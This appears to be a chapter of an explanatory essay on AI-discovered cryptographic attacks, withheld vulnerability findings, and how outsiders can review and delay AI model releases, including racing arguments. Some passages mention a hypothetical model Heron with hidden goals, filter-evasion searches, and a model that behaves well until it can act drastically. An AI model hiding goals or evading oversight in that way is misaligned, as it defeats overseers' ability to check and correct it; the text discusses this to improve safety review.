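Cryptographers also had to conduct an urgent review in November 2026, after Anthropic's unreleased Claude models found a new quantum attack on lattice problems. Two NIST standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on such problems. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that Anthropic sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November and published four papers on 30 November. By then the Guardian had reported that AI companies were withholding major discoveries in cryptography, and people online were speculating that someone had broken the encryption everybody uses.

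The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and companies, formed to assess such discoveries and advise on how to disclose them. Its members serve in a personal capacity. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) came out on the same day as the papers, two weeks after several members first saw the results.

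The panel found that the attack does not break either standard. The attack matters because the number of steps it needs grows relatively slowly as the lattices get larger. If an attack takes 2ⁿ steps, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 doubles the exponent. The new attack's step count grows more like *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*. In the simplest case, *n*^(log₂ *n*), the same doubling raises the count only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. But the real formula has other large factors, and ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and become more secure by using more components of that size. CIRG estimated that attacking even their smallest versions this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations (a 302-digit number), vastly more than older attacks need.

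This was a much easier question than whether the standards are secure, because the panel had a written attack and could work out the resources it would need. The panel could not do the same for attacks that nobody has written yet, and it expected somebody to improve this one soon. It therefore recommended that people keep moving to the new standards, choose the strongest version they can, combine schemes based on different mathematics, and build systems that let them replace a scheme quickly.

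Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, agreed a day later that users need not do anything yet, and warned that a hasty change of keys would be riskier than the attack. He expected it to take weeks or months to work out the full consequences. On 3 December NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards. According to Otto, however, Anthropic had become somewhat less confident in the mathematics behind the two standards over the long run, though it still ranked them among the strongest available.

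### What stayed unpublished

Outsiders could check the lattice papers line by line, but not a second set of discoveries. On 2 December, three US agencies announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that each had found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had told the government promptly, and said the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They did not name the affected systems and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Both companies are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned.

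There are good reasons not to publish a working attack on systems that people still use, but the secrecy left everyone else guessing. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how one expert tried to infer the weakness from the list of algorithms in the NSA's guidance, while Bruce Schneier passed on a source's claim that a widely used elliptic curve was broken. Soghoian also points out that NIST's expression of confidence seems to refer only to the published lattice work. He worries that frightened organisations will rush to replace their encryption and bring down important systems.

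CIRG asked AI companies to share their failures too, including what they attacked, which systems resisted and how much effort went into each. If Anthropic spent a great deal of effort trying to break AES with its models and failed, that is new evidence for AES, but nobody can use it in the survival formula without knowing *t*.

### AI as a reviewer

The attack on the HAWK signature scheme gives a better idea of what AI can add to a public competition. Anyone had been free to try to break HAWK since 2022, and it had passed two rounds of NIST's review, according to a newsletter from the company Qtonic Quantum. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview developed and verified the attack in about 60 hours, using many AI agents at once. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of finding a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ steps, a factor of about 67 million. The larger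 versions also lost much of their security margin but remain impractical to attack.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says the attack significantly weakens HAWK but does not affect systems in use. Anthropic had told HAWK's designers about it in June. Qtonic Quantum reports that the designers withdrew the scheme 17 hours after the attack became public on 28 July. They could act that quickly only because they had already had weeks to check the mathematics.

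*AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that a separate team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK by a different mathematical route. This is good news for reviewers, because different AI systems can evidently find different attacks. It also means that others besides Anthropic could find a weakness. If HAWK had already been protecting people's software updates, attackers might have found one at about the same time as the reviewers.

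Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted in Willison (2026), thinks AI became good at breaking ciphers at the best possible moment, because NIST is still choosing new standards. If some of the candidates survive AI attacks, people will have better reasons to trust them. The timing is much worse for older schemes that are already widely used, as the discoveries announced in December showed.

AI reviewers propose many false attacks along with the real ones. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026) had AI agents propose large numbers of attacks on published schemes. Almost none survived an exact test. The agents had to supply a concrete example of each failure and a control test, and a researcher then decided whether the result was a real break. This process broke eight published constructions. One was a commitment scheme, which is meant to work like a sealed envelope,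 but its owner could open it to show any message. For three other targets, the agents found no attack, but the researchers found that the guarantees were narrower than a reader might think.

This arrangement suits the parts of AI safety where someone can check the answer. An AI can try a million ways to get past Heron's filter overnight, and a chemist can examine the few that seem to work. The arrangement works badly for broader claims, such as an AI reviewer's report that Heron has no hidden goals, because no exact test exists for checking them. The reviewer may also share Heron's faults, particularly if Larkfield trained both. Using several AI reviewers may not help, because they may all miss the same thing, as the coding agents did in the experiment by Ron and colleagues.

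### Making a short review go further

Outsiders can save time by reviewing a method thoroughly and each new model lightly. They could spend a year attacking Larkfield's way of building filters, then a week on each new filter. But a method that worked on the last model may fail on a more capable one, and Larkfield would be tempted to call every new model a small change, as Boeing did with MCAS. The outsiders, not Larkfield, should therefore decide which changes need another full review.

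Setting criteria in advance saves time because nobody has to argue about the standard once a model is ready for release. It also makes a bad result harder to explain away. If Anthropic had written down beforehand which employees it would contact again in its survey about Opus 4.6, it would probably have noticed that the rule was lopsided. The criteria should also cover unclear results, since tests now often become too easy before anyone can replace them. For a high-stakes design, an unclear result should delay the release by default.

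In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a few users first and to more only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose Heron gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of 100,000. A first stage of 10,000 conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of including any such advice. A second stage of a million should include about ten cases. If Larkfield notices them and stops the release there, it avoids the roughly 1,000 cases that a full release of 100 million conversations would cause.

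Staging works for faults that are fairly common, visible and individually small. It does little to protect against a model that behaves well until it has a chance to do something drastic, and it doesn't prevent a catastrophe in the first stage. Developers also use new models internally before releasing them, so the stages have to start there. Anthropic has introduced a small version of this, a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones.

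Auditors can also keep working after the release. With a continuous audit, which Brundage and colleagues include in full in their highest level, AAL-4, auditors would at least notice when Larkfield loosened Heron's filter. They would be less reliable at finding unknown flaws before attackers do. If auditors do a fifth of all the searching after release, and everyone searches equally well, they will find a given flaw first only one time in five. Better access can improve their odds, and a company can often repair a filter within days, but neither helps with flaws that let someone steal the weights.

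### Waiting

The remaining option is to delay. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved pretraining, the first large stage of training, from November to January, and that it wants other companies to do the same. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) instead describes a delay to the release, and quotes Amodei as saying it could last longer if the company is "not satisfied" with its progress by January.

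*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the announcement came amid growing criticism of Anthropic from people who work on AI safety, and that the company's shares rose on the news. Investors did not punish it for waiting, at least that day. Six weeks can be enough to build a better safeguard, but by the survival calculation, it adds little evidence that the safeguard works.

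The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence opposes building AI that far surpasses humans until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, along with strong public support. This resembles a cryptographic competition with no closing date, because developers would have to persuade the experts before building it, however long that took.

Wei Dai supports that view in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), which looks back at MIRI's old plan to build a safe, world-changing AI itself. He argues the plan was bad even if alignment had turned out to be easy, because a small team could never have been justifiably confident that it had found every hidden problem. A cautious team would never have switched the AI on, which made the project pointless, and a team willing to switch it on would have been reckless. The plan would also have given a few people enormous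 power that most of the world would not have trusted them with. Dai thinks it encouraged others, including the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race.

One reply to Dai, which its writer called about a quarter devil's advocacy, accepts most of these faults but denies that anyone can avoid them. It argues that a large international project would still have to rely on doubtful philosophy and would miss hidden problems. If the project paused to wait for a global consensus, somebody else would build the AI in the meantime. The writer also doubts that MIRI's plan did much to start the race, since DeepMind probably didn't expect MIRI to succeed. On this view, a bad plan can be the best one available, and Dai has to propose an alternative.

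Dai's alternative was to delay AI and use the time to raise more exceptionally intelligent people, for example through embryo selection, who might then solve the problem. The objection was that today's geniuses have done more to advance dangerous AI than to make it safe, so more of them might just speed everything up. Dai's case for delay requires some use of the time that improves safety faster than it improves AI, though it need not be this one.

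Another participant thought Carl Shulman had turned out to be partly right in expecting a good team to stop if it could not show its design to be safe. MIRI did some years of confidential research, concluded that its approach was not going to work, and changed course. This is a real example of a team stopping, but a weaker test than the one Dai had in mind, because MIRI gave up research that was going badly rather than a finished AI that seemed to work.

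The argument about racing predates OpenAI and Anthropic. A commenter on *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane* pointed out in 2012 that if funding grows slowly, a team with few safeguards can afford to start earlier. It also works faster, so it will probably finish first. Suppose governments could pay for a careless AI in 2090 but a careful one only in 2120. The commenter expected at least one government to refuse to wait 30 years, because the winner might control the whole future. Someone objected that no sensible person would race towards a provable disaster. But a proof that one design is safe doesn't prove the others are deadly, so a government could always hope its own would turn out well.

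A made-up example shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose Larkfield has a powerful new system with a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and another year of review would halve that. A less careful rival, whose system carries a 20 per cent risk, may finish during the year, and only the first system to appear matters. If the chance that the rival gets there first is *p*, waiting leads to a total risk of

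5% × (1 − *p*) + 20% × *p* = 5% + 15% × *p*

Waiting is better when this is below 10 per cent, which happens when *p* is below one third. An agreement that also held the rival back would make *p* small, which is why Anthropic asked others to delay too. Outside checks would make such an agreement easier to trust, because each company could find out whether the other was keeping to it.

Without an agreement, Larkfield has to guess all of these numbers itself. It may well exaggerate how careless its rivals are and how close they are to finishing, since both mistakes favour releasing now. It is also poorly placed to know that its own risk is 10 per cent and not 40, which the extra year of review was meant to establish.
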